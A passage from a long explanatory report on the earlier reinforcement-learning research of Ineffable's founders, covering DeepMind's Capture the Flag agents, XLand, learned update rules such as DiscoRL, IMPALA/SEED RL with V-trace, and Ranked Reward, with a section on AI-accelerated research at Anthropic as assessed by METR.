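DeepMind's Capture the Flag project came a year earlier and used no recordings of human play. The game was a modified version of Quake III Arena, in which each player sees a three-dimensional world through a character's eyes. Two teams try to take the flag from each other's base and carry it home. Tagging an opponent sends them back to their base. The team with the most captures after five minutes wins.

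In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents together over about 450,000 games. The agents played two against two, with teammates and opponents of similar skill, on a new computer-generated map each game. Each agent received only the pixels on its screen and the points on the scoreboard. It could not send messages to its teammate, so any cooperation had to come from watching what the other player did.

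A five-minute game contains 4,500 steps, so a single result at the end gives an agent very little to learn from. A self-play agent learned nothing when the team rewarded it only for winning. It improved when they used the game's ordinary points as rewards, but levelled off below strong human players.

Their solution was to let the agents' rewards change during training. Each agent had its own table of rewards for 13 events, such as picking up the flag or tagging an opponent, and learned to maximize those rewards through ordinary reinforcement learning. A slower process compared the agents by how often they won. An agent that did badly against another copied the better one's network and reward table, and the system then changed some of the copied numbers by 20% at random. If a slightly higher reward for tagging helps a copy win more games, other agents will copy it, and the higher reward will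 spread.

Early in training, agents got a large reward for picking up the other team's flag. Later that reward shrank, while the reward for tagging and the penalty for losing a flag both doubled. People had chosen the 13 events and made winning the goal, but they did not have to decide how much each event was worth.

The team then held a tournament with 40 people experienced in this type of game. A pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. No all-human team beat two agents, and a person paired with an agent had about a 5% chance of doing so. In a survey afterwards, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players.

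Fast reactions explain some of this. Agents fired at a newly visible opponent after about 0.26 seconds and hit 80% of the time, while people took about 0.56 seconds and hit 48% of the time. In *Capture the Flag*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) therefore trained new agents that saw everything about a quarter of a second late. Strong human players still won only 21% of their games against these agents.

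After six hours of practice on a single fixed map, two professional games testers consistently beat the original agents by drawing the agents' usual routes and coordinating their attacks to avoid them. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25% of games. The agents' skills worked on new maps, but the agents did not adapt to opponents who were studying them. This is a good reason to doubt that 30 ladder games per race could have revealed all of AlphaStar's weaknesses.

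The size of the problem probably explains much of the contrast with AlphaStar's dismal result without human data. A Capture the Flag agent chose among 540 actions at each step and earned points throughout the game. A beginner acting at random will sometimes touch a flag, but almost never build and use an air force in StarCraft II.

### Czarnecki's later research

Czarnecki went on to study why training against a population works. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) separate skill, where a better player beats a worse one, from style, where players of equal skill can beat each other in a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A). They hypothesize that the games people enjoy have few styles at the very bottom of the skill range, an enormous number at low to middling skill, and few again at the top. Drawn with skill as height and the amount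 of cycling as width, such a game looks like a spinning top.

They proved that the cycles can be very long. In the proof, players use their early moves as a code to tell each other which strategy they are following. One of them then loses on purpose, according to a list fixed in advance in which strategy 1 loses to strategy 2, strategy 2 to strategy 3, and so on until the last one loses to strategy 1. If each player can send n bits while a win and a loss are both still possible, the game contains a cycle of about 2^n strategies. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, which gives a cycle of 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, which gives a cycle whose length has 302 digits.

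Nobody would play most of these strategies on purpose, since a player using them isn't trying very hard to win. But a training method can cycle among them for a long time unless its population of agents is large enough. Suppose rock, paper and scissors form the lowest level of some larger game. If the population contains only one of them, each new agent has to beat only that one, and training can circle forever. If it contains all three, a new agent has to beat all three, which none of them can do, so it has to come from a higher level of skill.

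The proof covers long cycles but not the whole spinning-top shape. For the shape, Czarnecki and colleagues rely on measurements of nine games, all of which showed it. The theory helps explain the league's size, and it suggests that a population can safely shrink as its members approach the top.

A year later Czarnecki helped build XLand, which generated the games as well as the maps. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes its simulated worlds, which have ramps, platforms, up to three players and movable cubes, balls, pyramids and slabs. Goals combine simple relations (being near something, on it, holding it or seeing it) using "and", "or" and "not". In hide and seek, for instance, the seeker earns a reward for every step when it can see the hider, and the hider earns one for every step when it is out of sight.

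The system kept choosing new tasks that were neither too hard nor too easy for the agent's current ability. In a shorter experiment, removing this selection cut performance by about 65%. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) reports that each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. None of the training used records of human play.

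The agents then scored in every test task that a human could have solved, including games unlike any in their training. To score, though, an agent only had to satisfy the goal for at least one moment in two minutes. In one test, an agent had to reach a pyramid on a higher floor with no ramp. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, froze the slab in place with a gadget, and climbed it. DeepMind acknowledged that such behaviour often looked accidental, even though it happened consistently.

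XLand is probably the closest earlier work to the simulations Silver has described for Ineffable. Its agents could handle new combinations of a few human-chosen shapes, colours and relations, which is still a long way from rediscovering physics.

### How the field has changed

All this work is five to eight years old. In 2025 and 2026, most prominent work on general-purpose agents has started from LLMs. Researchers still use self-play, but often with a language model that plays word games against a copy of itself, or that sets itself problems and then solves them. Companies also run teams of LLM agents in which one divides up a job and the others do the parts. These agents can talk to each other in plain English from the start, whereas the Capture the Flag agents had no language.

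DeepMind's work on virtual worlds has moved in the same direction. NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3* describes how the company's SIMA 2 agent uses Gemini to navigate several commercial-style 3D games. Julian Togelius, who studies games and AI at NYU, called the result interesting because earlier attempts to train one system to play many games had failed. Ineffable would give up the head start Gemini provides and return to something more like XLand, with far more computing power than researchers had in 2021.

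### Is Ineffable rebuilding the AlphaStar team?

The Next Web's idea of a rebuilt DeepMind team considerably exaggerates how much of the team has joined Ineffable. The AlphaStar paper has 42 authors, including Silver and three of the six cofounders, but none of the other 38 appears in Fortune's list. Oriol Vinyals, who led the AlphaStar team with Silver, left Google DeepMind in August 2026 but is not one of the six.

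The claim looks better if one counts contributions instead of names. The paper lists 20 people as equal contributors, including Silver, Apps, Czarnecki and Oh. Silver, Czarnecki and Oh were also three of its six main writers, and Apps was one of five people who managed the project. Espeholt was not an author, but AlphaStar and the Capture the Flag agents both used V-trace, a method from Espeholt's IMPALA paper for learning from slightly out-of-date experience. One of AlphaStar's new training methods also resembled Oh's earlier work on learning from an agent's own best games.

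Ineffable has hired a small but important part of the AlphaStar team, plus the inventor of one of its tools. People starting a company tend to hire those they have already worked with and trust, which is a simpler explanation for these hires than a plan to rebuild anything. Oh's more recent work on having machines discover update rules may matter more to the company than Oh's work on StarCraft.

Czarnecki's appointment as head of science is better evidence of Ineffable's research plans. Between 2018 and 2021 he worked on populations of agents, the theory of why those populations need to be large, and worlds that generate their own tasks. At least some of Ineffable's early experiments will probably involve groups of agents.

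But a head of science also oversees other people's ideas, and Czarnecki's last job, at Fundamental, had little to do with games, so his interests are evidently wider. His record also doesn't show what Ineffable would reward its agents for. In AlphaStar, people chose to reward winning; in Capture the Flag, winning with the help of 13 listed events; and in XLand, a set of goals built from a short list of relations.

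## AI that discovers its own learning rules

Junhyuk Oh, who will run reinforcement learning at Ineffable, has tried to automate how an agent changes after it receives a reward. People still choose the reward itself. The two main papers in this line of work, from 2020 and 2025, both have Oh as a lead author and Silver as the last author.

### An update rule written by hand

The simplest update rules move an estimate part of the way towards the reward an action has just earned. That isn't enough for a long game, where most actions earn nothing at the time. The usual solution is a value function, which estimates for every situation how much reward the agent will collect from there on. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced temporal-difference learning, which updates these estimates after every step instead of waiting for the game to end. It extended an older psychological model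 of how animals learn, according to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*. The rule is:

new value = old value + step size × (reward + discount × value of the next situation − old value)

The discount is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose an agent values its current situation at 4. It acts, earns 1 point and reaches a situation it values at 10. With a step size of 0.1 and a discount of 0.9, the new value of the first situation is 4 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 × 10 − 4) = 4.6. The estimate rises before the game ends, because the first situation led to a promising one. Researchers call learning one estimate from another bootstrapping.

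In practice, the step size and discount are often lower. *A deep reinforcement learning account of competition and integration*, a study of navigation, uses a closely related rule with a step size of 0.001 and a discount of 0.99. At that discount, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value.

People made every choice in the formula. They decided what the agent should predict (future reward), what each prediction should move towards, and how the agent should use its predictions. Somebody else might have had the agent predict how soon the next reward will come, or something that has no name.

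### Learned Policy Gradient

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel et al., 2020), which Czarnecki and Silver coauthored, describes a machine that makes those choices. The system, Learned Policy Gradient, replaces the formula with a neural network, and training that network means searching for a better update rule.

In each situation, the agent outputs a probability for each action and a list of 30 numbers with no predefined meaning. After every 20 steps, the update network receives a record of the rewards, the probability of each action the agent took, and the 30 numbers before and after each step. The network works backwards through this record. For each step, it outputs how much more or less likely the chosen action should become and what the 30 numbers should have been.

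The network does not receive the picture on the screen or a list of the available actions, so the same rule can train one agent on a small grid and another on an Atari game with different controls.

At first the 30 numbers have no effect on what the agent does. They become useful only if the search produces a rule that both predicts something worthwhile and uses the prediction. Needing both at once made the search unstable. The team added several restraints, including a penalty on large updates, and found that training tended to break down if any one was missing.

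The 15 training environments were tiny and fell into three families. In two families, the agent moves around a grid, often 11 squares by 11, collecting objects worth 1 point or −1. The objects stay put in one family and change places in the other. In the third, called delayed chains, the agent's first action determines a reward that arrives only at the end.

On most of these environments, the learned rule beat A2C, a standard hand-written algorithm from 2016. A version that was given an ordinary value function, and so didn't have to work out what to predict, did much worse. A small network could calculate the ordinary value function from the 30 numbers almost as accurately as from temporal-difference estimates. It could also recover values for lower discounts, which a single temporal-difference estimate does not contain. So the search had rediscovered something like a value function, with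 extra information in it.

The researchers then used the rule, unchanged, to train agents on Atari games. The agents scored better than humans on 14 games, which is impressive for a rule discovered in grid and chain environments. They did worse than A2C overall, though they beat it on Tutankham. They learned Breakout slowly and settled on a mediocre strategy in Yars' Revenge. People also had to pick settings such as the step size by hand for each new environment, as they do with ordinary algorithms.

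The Atari results improved quickly as the team added toy environments, especially the delayed chains. Oh and colleagues suggested that if the approach succeeded, researchers might stop developing algorithms by hand and focus on building the right set of environments. That is fairly close to what Ineffable has said it will do.

### How DiscoRL searches for a rule

DiscoRL, published in *Nature* in October 2025, uses the same basic idea with far more computing power and real games instead of toy worlds. DeepMind's project page describes the method (Oh, Kemaev et al., 2025).

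Each agent again has a policy and some predictions without a preset meaning. Agents normally learn by minimising a loss, a number that measures how far their outputs are from their targets. In DiscoRL, a "meta-network" supplies that loss by producing targets from the agent's predictions and rewards over a stretch of play. The agent's network then adjusts its outputs towards them. The meta-network starts with random values, so the agents learn nothing useful from its first targets.

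A large population of agents shares this meta-network, and each agent plays in its own environment. After the agents have updated themselves several times, the system measures how well they perform and calculates a "meta-gradient", which shows how to change the meta-network so that agents that learn from it would earn more reward.

A made-up example with one adjustable number, w, shows the calculation. Going left always earns 4 points, while going right earns either 10 points or none, with equal chance. Every agent starts with a 50% chance of going right. The update rule raises the chance of repeating an action by w times the reward it earned. Four agents take one turn each.

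| Action and reward | Chance of going right if w = 0.01 | Chance of going right if w = 0.02 | Change in average reward from the higher w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 10 | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| Right, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Left, 4 | 0.46 | 0.42 | −0.04 |
| Left, 4 | 0.46 | 0.42 | −0.04 |

An agent that goes right with probability p earns 4 + p points on average, which gives the last column. Over the four agents, the higher w adds 0.005 points on average, so the system would raise w slightly. One reason to use a large population is that with only one agent, the system might have raised w a lot or lowered it, depending on that agent's luck.

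The real meta-network has an enormous number of adjustable values, and each agent makes many updates before the system measures its performance. Computing the meta-gradient requires tracing each value's effect back through all those updates, which takes a lot of memory. Much of the project was therefore engineering, led by Iurii Kemaev, who is not among Ineffable's six cofounders.

### How good are the discovered rules?

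The team found two rules, Disco57 using the 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark, and Disco103 using those games plus two more collections, ProcGen and DMLab-30. The results below come from *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, a detailed summary of the *Nature* paper. "Held out" means the team did not use the benchmark to find the rule.

| Benchmark | Disco57 | Disco103 |
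|---|---|---|
| Atari, 57 console games | Used in the search; scored 13.86 | Used in the search; about the same |
| ProcGen, 16 games with computer-generated levels | Held out; beat published methods | Used in the search; higher |
| DMLab-30, 30 tasks in 3D worlds | Held out | Used in the search; higher |
| Crafter, a survival game | Held out; competitive | Held out; human level |
| NetHack, a dungeon game | Held out; third on a 2021 competition's leaderboard | Held out; higher |
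| Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes | Held out | Held out; close to MuZero, a leading DeepMind system |

Even on a held-out benchmark, new agents still had to learn each game from the beginning. What carried over was the way they learned.

The figure of 13.86 is an interquartile mean. Researchers put each game on a common scale, where 0 is random play and 1 is a human tester's score, then discard the lowest and highest quarters of the results and average the rest. If eight games give 0.2, 0.8, 1, 2, 4, 5, 30 and 200, the ordinary mean is about 30, mostly because of one game, while the interquartile mean is 3, the average of 1, 2, 4 and 5. On this measure, Disco57's agents beat random play by about 14 times as much as the human did. The measure ignores the worst quarter of the games, so an agent could fail at a dozen of them without affecting the result.

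DeepMind's result beat earlier hand-designed rules, but Codesota, a site that collects benchmark scores, ranks it fifth of twelve on Atari in its entry *Disco57*. The site probably mixes means, medians and interquartile means, which would make its ranking unreliable.

A more serious problem is that the search for Disco57 used the same Atari games that produced its best-known score. Researchers have also spent years tuning hand-written algorithms for Atari, but the held-out benchmarks are better evidence. Disco57 did well on those without clearly beating every other method.

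The comparison between the two rules supports DeepMind's claim about scale. Adding 46 environments to the search barely changed the Atari score and improved results everywhere else. Since the team increased the number of environments, their variety and the computing power together, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

In November 2026, Gaspard (*GREMLIN*, 2026) ran a small outside test comparing Disco103 with DQN, the algorithm behind DeepMind's early Atari agents. The table gives the mean score of five agents per game after 4 million steps.

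| Task | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 441 | 389 |

An algorithm more than ten years old won on four of the six tasks, and the gap on Seaquest is small compared with the variation between agents. But the conditions were unusual for Disco103. Its agents had small networks that received the console's 128 bytes of memory or a few physical measurements instead of pictures, and DeepMind's Atari agents had trained for 200 million steps. The test doesn't refute the published results, but it suggests that Disco103 can't be counted on to beat an ordinary algorithm on a small problem with a small budget.

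Another November study, *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), tested Disco103 on groups of agents learning together. It behaved differently from MAPPO, a common hand-designed method for groups, and neither larger networks nor 432 runs with different settings removed the difference. In a flocking task, better settings clearly helped MAPPO but barely affected Disco103. If Ineffable trains agents in groups, it may have to search for a learning rule in groups too.

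### Other kinds of "learning to learn"

Researchers use the term meta-learning for several projects that have little to do with finding a new rule. The most modest is tuning, which might change the discount in the temporal-difference formula from 0.9 to 0.95 while an agent trains, but would leave the formula itself unchanged. Silver worked on tuning methods before DiscoRL.

Other researchers train agents to adapt quickly. After practising on thousands of mazes, such an agent may solve a new maze within a few tries, because it has learned what mazes are like and how to explore them. That skill is limited to that agent and to similar tasks. A learning rule like Disco103 can train a different network on a completely different game, but the new agent may need millions of steps.

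A third approach is to have an LLM write learning algorithms as code, test them, and then ask the LLM for better ones. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system found new algorithms for games with hidden information, including one that beat the best existing methods. *DiscoGen* (2026) generates practice problems for such systems. In one, an LLM develops a reinforcement learning algorithm on the games Breakout and Freeway, and its score also depends on games it cannot see.

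Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), mostly from the University of Oxford, compared these approaches in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* They trained neural networks to replace parts of a learning algorithm, tried to compress those networks into smaller networks or readable formulas, and asked OpenAI's o3-mini to write alternatives in code. They did not test DiscoRL, which came out later.

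The LLM did surprisingly well when the component had few inputs. Its version of one loss function was worse than the neural networks' on the training tasks but better on new ones. The LLM also needed far fewer trials, and people could read what it wrote. But it failed badly at designing an optimiser with about 20 inputs, and it needed a decent algorithm to start from. The team could not find a suitable one for Learned Policy Gradient, so they left the LLM out of that comparison. They concluded that trained neural networks scaled best but needed many more trials and produced rules that are almost impossible to interpret.

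This supports Oh's choice of a neural network for a complicated rule. It gives less support to the meta-gradient, since Goldie and colleagues cite earlier work in which evolutionary search (keeping random changes that help) often found better algorithms. They also ran each search only once because of the cost. The finding that LLMs can't handle many inputs may well be out of date, since it is based on o3-mini, an early 2025 model.

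### Cost, human design and games

The search for Disco103 used 2,048 of Google's TPUv3 processor cores for 60 hours, or about 123,000 core-hours. Most university groups could not afford that, but it is a small expense for a company with $1.1 billion. At an assumed price of $1 per core-hour, it would cost around $123,000, although failed attempts and staff would add a lot. The search for Disco57 needed about 600 million steps per Atari game to reach its best rule, about as many as three ordinary experiments on each game. DeepMind released the code and Disco103 under an open-source licence, so anyone can reuse the rule without repeating the search.

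Gaspard also tried a much smaller search, using about 616 hours of graphics-card time and 16 games made of random neural networks. The resulting rule beat its untrained starting point on all 26 test games, but was worse than DQN on every game that people had designed. So the method can work with little compute, but nobody has yet shown that it can produce a competitive rule that way.

Another criticism is that DiscoRL automates less than its name suggests. People designed the agent's network, the general form of the loss and the procedure that trains the meta-network. They also kept a conventional value estimate alongside the predictions that have no preset meaning. The machine therefore did not create the rule from nothing, but it could still have found a better rule within this design, which is DeepMind's narrower claim.

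 The objection matters more for Ineffable, whose superlearner is supposed to owe people much less.

The evidence also comes almost entirely from games with a fixed set of buttons and a clear score. Robots, which need smooth movements, would be a different test. The update rule takes in rewards and predictions but not the game itself, so in principle it could work anywhere that supplies a reward, and the held-out results support this for other games. But the search also needs a reward to tell good rules from bad ones. The Next Web points out that most useful tasks have no clear score, and a better update rule would not supply one.

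### Does hiring Oh point to automated research?

Kahn infers from Oh's record that Ineffable will use "automated reinforcement learning research" to reach superintelligence faster, but the company has not said so. Oh also led the reinforcement learning on AlphaStar and has worked with Silver for years, so Silver might have wanted Oh in this job even if the company had no plans to search for another update rule.

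Still, the inference is probably right, and there is more evidence for it than Kahn gives. Kahn dates Oh's work on discovering algorithms to 2025, but it goes back at least to 2020, and Czarnecki worked on the earlier paper. Oh, Czarnecki and Silver, three of the seven people Ineffable calls cofounders, have therefore published on the subject together. The method also improves with more varied environments, and Ineffable plans to build many simulations. It would be strange if the company didn't at least try it. It is much harder to tell from one appointment whether this will be central to its research or a side project.

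### Recursive self-improvement and the LLM route

Kahn connects Oh's work to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve future versions of themselves with little or no human help. Several companies are pursuing it, including Recursive Superintelligence, which raised $650 million in May 2026.

DiscoRL is not an example of it. The agents play games and do no research, and the procedure that improves the meta-network stays the same throughout, so the search gives people a better rule for training agents but not a better way to search for rules. Researchers could try using a discovered rule to run the next search. Learned Policy Gradient outperformed a standard algorithm of the same family as the one that had trained it, which is a small hint that this might help. But each round would have to make the next one more productive, and the gains could just as easily run out after a round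 or two.

The companies that build LLMs are automating research much more broadly. Their models write code, run experiments and help with almost every part of making the next model. The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

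METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up.

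Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Other findings support it, though. In July, METR (2026) analysed Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Research need not have sped up as much, because coding is only part of the job. But if the code was as good as before, METR's economic models all implied that researchers were getting more than twice as much done. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models were improving quickly at the skills that matter for AI research, and reported that those skills were becoming harder to measure.

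None of this is full recursive self-improvement either, because people still direct the work. But it already helps people build new models faster, whereas nobody has shown that DiscoRL speeds up research as a whole. An LLM can also suggest changes to any part of a system, including its simulations and engineering, while DiscoRL changes only the update rule.

Because the meta-network learns only from agents' experience, Oh's method fits Ineffable's aim of doing without human data and can find rules that no person would have thought to write down. Ineffable's staff can still use LLMs as tools, since the company's commitment covers only what the superlearner learns from. They may find that the quickest way to improve an agent is to have an LLM write its learning algorithm.

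## Training systems and practice worlds: the work of Espeholt and Laterre

An update rule needs experience, and producing it is a large part of the work of reinforcement learning. A company that pretrains an LLM can collect its text beforehand, then copy it, shuffle it and divide it among thousands of chips, but an agent's experience doesn't exist until the agent has acted. That experience also goes out of date, because every update changes the agent's policy, so older records come from a slightly different policy.

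A standard Atari experiment uses 200 million frames of play, which would take about 39 days at the console's normal speed of 60 frames a second. Running many copies of the game at once shortens this, but the copies don't all finish at the same time. Suppose three simulators each need one second to produce a stretch of play and a fourth needs five. If the training program waits for all four before each update, it gets four stretches every five seconds, and the three fast simulators are idle most of the time. If no simulator waits, they produce 16 stretches in the same five seconds. Espeholt's best-known research is about collecting the extra 12 stretches without ruining the training.

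### IMPALA and stale experience

*IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) divides training between two kinds of program, actors and a learner. Each actor copies the latest policy, plays a game with it for a fixed number of steps, and puts a record in a queue. The record contains the actor's observations, actions and rewards, and how likely its policy was to choose each action. The learner, which runs on a GPU (a graphics chip that is fast at neural networks), takes batches of records from the queue and updates the network. The actors and the learner never wait for each other to finish.

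After an actor copies the network, the learner may update it several times before reading the actor's record. The team corrects for this delay with V-trace, which weights each action according to how likely the current policy would be to take it.

Suppose the old policy chose some action half the time, and the current policy would choose it a fifth of the time. In 100 visits to the same situation, the actors took that action about 50 times, but the current policy would have taken it about 20 times. Counting each of the 50 as 0.4 of an action brings the total to 20. Statisticians call that 0.4, the new probability divided by the old one, an importance weight.

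Actions that have become more likely are harder to handle. If the probability has risen from 0.1 to 0.4, the weight is 4. Weights multiply over consecutive steps, so five such actions in a row would have a combined weight of 1,024, and one lucky record could outweigh hundreds of others. V-trace therefore puts a cap on the weights, which the team set at 1:

weight = the smaller of 1 and (new probability ÷ old probability)

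The learner then calculates a target for the value of each situation:

target = value + weight × (reward + discount × next value − value) + discount × weight × (next target − next value)

The first bracket is the error from temporal-difference learning. The last term passes on corrections from later steps, so the learner starts at the end of a record and works backwards. It then moves its value estimates towards the targets and multiplies each change to the policy by the weight.

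In the earlier example, an agent values its situation at 4, earns 1 point and reaches a situation it values at 10. With a discount of 0.9, the first bracket is 1 + 9 − 4 = 6. Suppose the later steps went better than expected, so the next situation's target is 12.

| Old probability | New probability | Weight | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 + 6 + 0.9 × 2 = 11.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 4 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.9 × 0.4 × 2 = 7.12 |
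| 0.1 | 0.4 | 4, capped at 1 | 4 + 6 + 0.9 × 2 = 11.8 |

Without the cap, the last target would be 35.2.

The cap makes training steadier but introduces an error. If the old policy chose each of two actions half the time and the current one chooses them 20% and 80% of the time, V-trace estimates the value of a policy that chooses them about 29% and 71% of the time. Espeholt and colleagues tried caps of 1, 10 and 100, and 1 worked best, so the error evidently did less harm than unsteady training would have.

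They tested the correction on five tasks in a simulated 3D world. To make the experience staler, they repeated the test with half of each batch drawn from a store of old records.

| Task | No correction | V-trace | No correction, with old records | V-trace, with old records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water maze | 40.3 | 46.8 | 35.0 | 47.1 |
| Keys and doors | 29.1 | 32.9 | 21.1 | 35.8 |
| Laser tag | 5.0 | 31.3 | 2.8 | 34.5 |
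| Finding goals | 94.9 | 229.2 | 85.0 | 250.8 |
| Collecting fruit | 16.1 | 43.8 | 11.2 | 46.9 |

Old records made the uncorrected agents worse at every task and the V-trace agents better. A simpler correction, which weighted the policy's changes but left the value targets unchanged, beat V-trace on the water maze in both tests.

IMPALA was also fast, handling 250,000 frames a second with 500 ordinary processors (CPUs) and one GPU. On a set of 30 tasks, it took about 10 hours to match the performance that A3C, the standard method at the time, reached in seven and a half days.

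Speed let the team train one network on many tasks at once. On the 30 3D tasks, the shared network averaged 46.5% of human performance, slightly more than the 44.5% averaged by 30 separately trained specialists. On Atari, the specialists did much better, averaging 958% of the human score, compared with 177% for a single network trained on all 57 games. A company that wants one system to learn everything would need to understand why the shared network did slightly better than specialists on the 3D tasks but much worse on Atari.

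### SEED RL

IMPALA's actors ran the neural network themselves, mostly on CPUs, which are slow at it. They also had to keep downloading new copies of the network. With a fairly small network and 100,000 observations a second, that meant moving about 148 gigabytes of data every second, only 2 of them observations.

*SEED RL* (Espeholt, Marinier and colleagues, 2019) moved the choice of actions from the actors to the learner. The actors now only ran the games, sending the learner an observation at every step and getting an action back. Because replies took time, each actor ran several games and worked on one while the others waited. The policy could also change in the middle of a record, so the later steps came from a more recent policy than they would have in IMPALA.

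The team measured the speed of both systems on the same kind of 3D tasks.

| System | Chips for the network | CPUs for the games | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | One Nvidia P100 GPU | 176 | 30,000 |
| SEED RL | One Nvidia P100 GPU | 44 | 19,000 |
| SEED RL | 2 TPU cores | 104 | 74,000 |
| SEED RL | 8 TPU cores | 520 | 330,000 |
| SEED RL | 64 TPU cores | 4,160 | 2.4 million |

Much of the 80-fold gain in the last row came from using more chips, and from using Google's TPUs instead of a GPU. On the same GPU, SEED RL was slower than IMPALA but cheaper to run, because it needed a quarter of the CPUs. With up to 8 TPU cores, agents learned as much from each frame as they had with IMPALA. With 64 cores they learned much less per frame, so they didn't learn 80 times as fast.

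The team reported cutting the cost of each experiment by 40% to 80%, which was probably the more useful result. Espeholt (2020), in *Massively Scaling Reinforcement Learning with SEED RL*, estimated that IMPALA would have needed about 14,000 CPUs to match SEED RL's top speed.

Espeholt wrote that post as a research engineer at Google Research in Amsterdam, but the IMPALA paper lists him at DeepMind. He was therefore Silver's colleague by 2018, before moving to another part of Google. The IMPALA paper's acknowledgements thank Silver for comments, though he is not an author.

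### The same problem in language models

SEED RL soon lost its lead. DeepMind's *Podracer architectures for scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a simpler system with similar costs, which reached 43 million frames a second on 2,048 TPU cores. But the idea of collecting experience and training at the same time has since become more important, because developers now use it to train LLMs.

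During post-training, an LLM gets its experience by writing answers. Some are a few words long and others run to many pages, so a system that waits for the longest one wastes a lot of computing time. *Stale but Stable* (2026) describes asynchronous training, which avoids this wait, as a core technique for large models.

*PipelineRL* (2025), from the software company ServiceNow, cites both of Espeholt's systems. It updates the model on the machines that generate text while they are partway through an answer. One answer can therefore come from several versions of the model, much as a SEED RL record could come from several policies. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the delay that builds up while the model writes an answer from the delay while the finished answer waits for the learner, which faster writing would do little to shorten.

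The closest relative of V-trace is *COPC* (October 2026), which also multiplies temporal-difference errors by bounded importance weights. It kept its advantage when the experience was 64 updates old, and it ran 1.7 times as fast as a version of PPO (a common reinforcement learning algorithm) that waited for every answer.

Researchers still disagree about the cap. In tests, *Stale but Stable* found that a fixed cap becomes fragile as experience gets older, so its method sets tighter caps for the stalest words. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that capping each answer separately leaves an error that remains however many answers the model writes to the same question. It proposes capping a group of answers together instead.

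Espeholt's expertise is therefore still relevant, but it doesn't give Ineffable a secret advantage, because the designs have been public for years and teams that train LLMs have adapted and extended them. Ineffable's version of the problem may also be harder. When an LLM solves mathematics problems, the environment is often just a program that checks the answer, and most of the cost is in running the model. A company that builds detailed simulated worlds also has to pay for those worlds.

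### Weather forecasting

Stale experience was not a problem in Espeholt's work on weather, which used radar and satellite records. *MetNet* (2020), on which Espeholt is the second of nine authors, describes a neural network that forecasts rain up to eight hours ahead for each square kilometre. During training, the network predicted rain from the readings up to some moment, and the training procedure compared its prediction with the rain that the radar later recorded.

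This is not reinforcement learning, because the network takes no actions and receives no rewards. Its forecasts don't change the weather, so the team could collect all the data beforehand.

*Skillful Twelve Hour Precipitation Forecasts using Large Context Neural Networks* (2021) described a later version that forecast up to 12 hours ahead, and *Deep Learning for Day Forecasts from Sparse Observations* (2023) described one that forecast up to 24. The 24-hour model predicted rainfall better overall than ENS, a leading physics-based forecast, but its advantage in predicting whether light rain would fall was limited to the first 15 hours of the forecast.

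### Ranked Reward

Laterre's research has focused more on the problems that agents practise on, and how to score them. He is the first of ten authors on *Ranked Reward* (Laterre, Cohen and colleagues, 2018), a July 2018 paper from InstaDeep about how an agent can get the benefits of self-play when it has no opponent. In the paper, the agent has to fit a set of rectangles or boxes into the smallest possible container. It can learn from its score, but a good packing and a perfect one score almost the same. In the two-dimensional puzzles, a perfect packing scored 1.00 and the next best 0.96.

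They solved this by having the agent compete with its own recent results. The system stores the last 250 scores and finds the 75th percentile, the score that about three-quarters of them don't exceed. A packing that beats this threshold earns a reward of 1, and one that falls short earns −1. A tie earns 1 or −1 with equal probability, because an agent that always won ties could earn full rewards without improving. A perfect packing always earns 1.

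Suppose the rectangles have a total area of 100, so the ideal container is a 10 by 10 square. In two dimensions, the score is the ideal width plus height, 20, divided by the width plus height of the agent's container. If the system stored only eight recent scores, they might be 0.80, 0.83, 0.83, 0.87, 0.87, 0.91, 0.95 and 0.95. The threshold is the 75th percentile, which here is the sixth score, 0.91. After more training, the scores might be 0.87, 0.91, 0.91, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 1.00 and 1.00, which raises the threshold to 0.95.

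| New packing | Score | Reward early on (threshold 0.91) | Reward later (threshold 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 by 11 | 0.95 | 1 | Coin flip |
| 10 by 12 | 0.91 | Coin flip | −1 |
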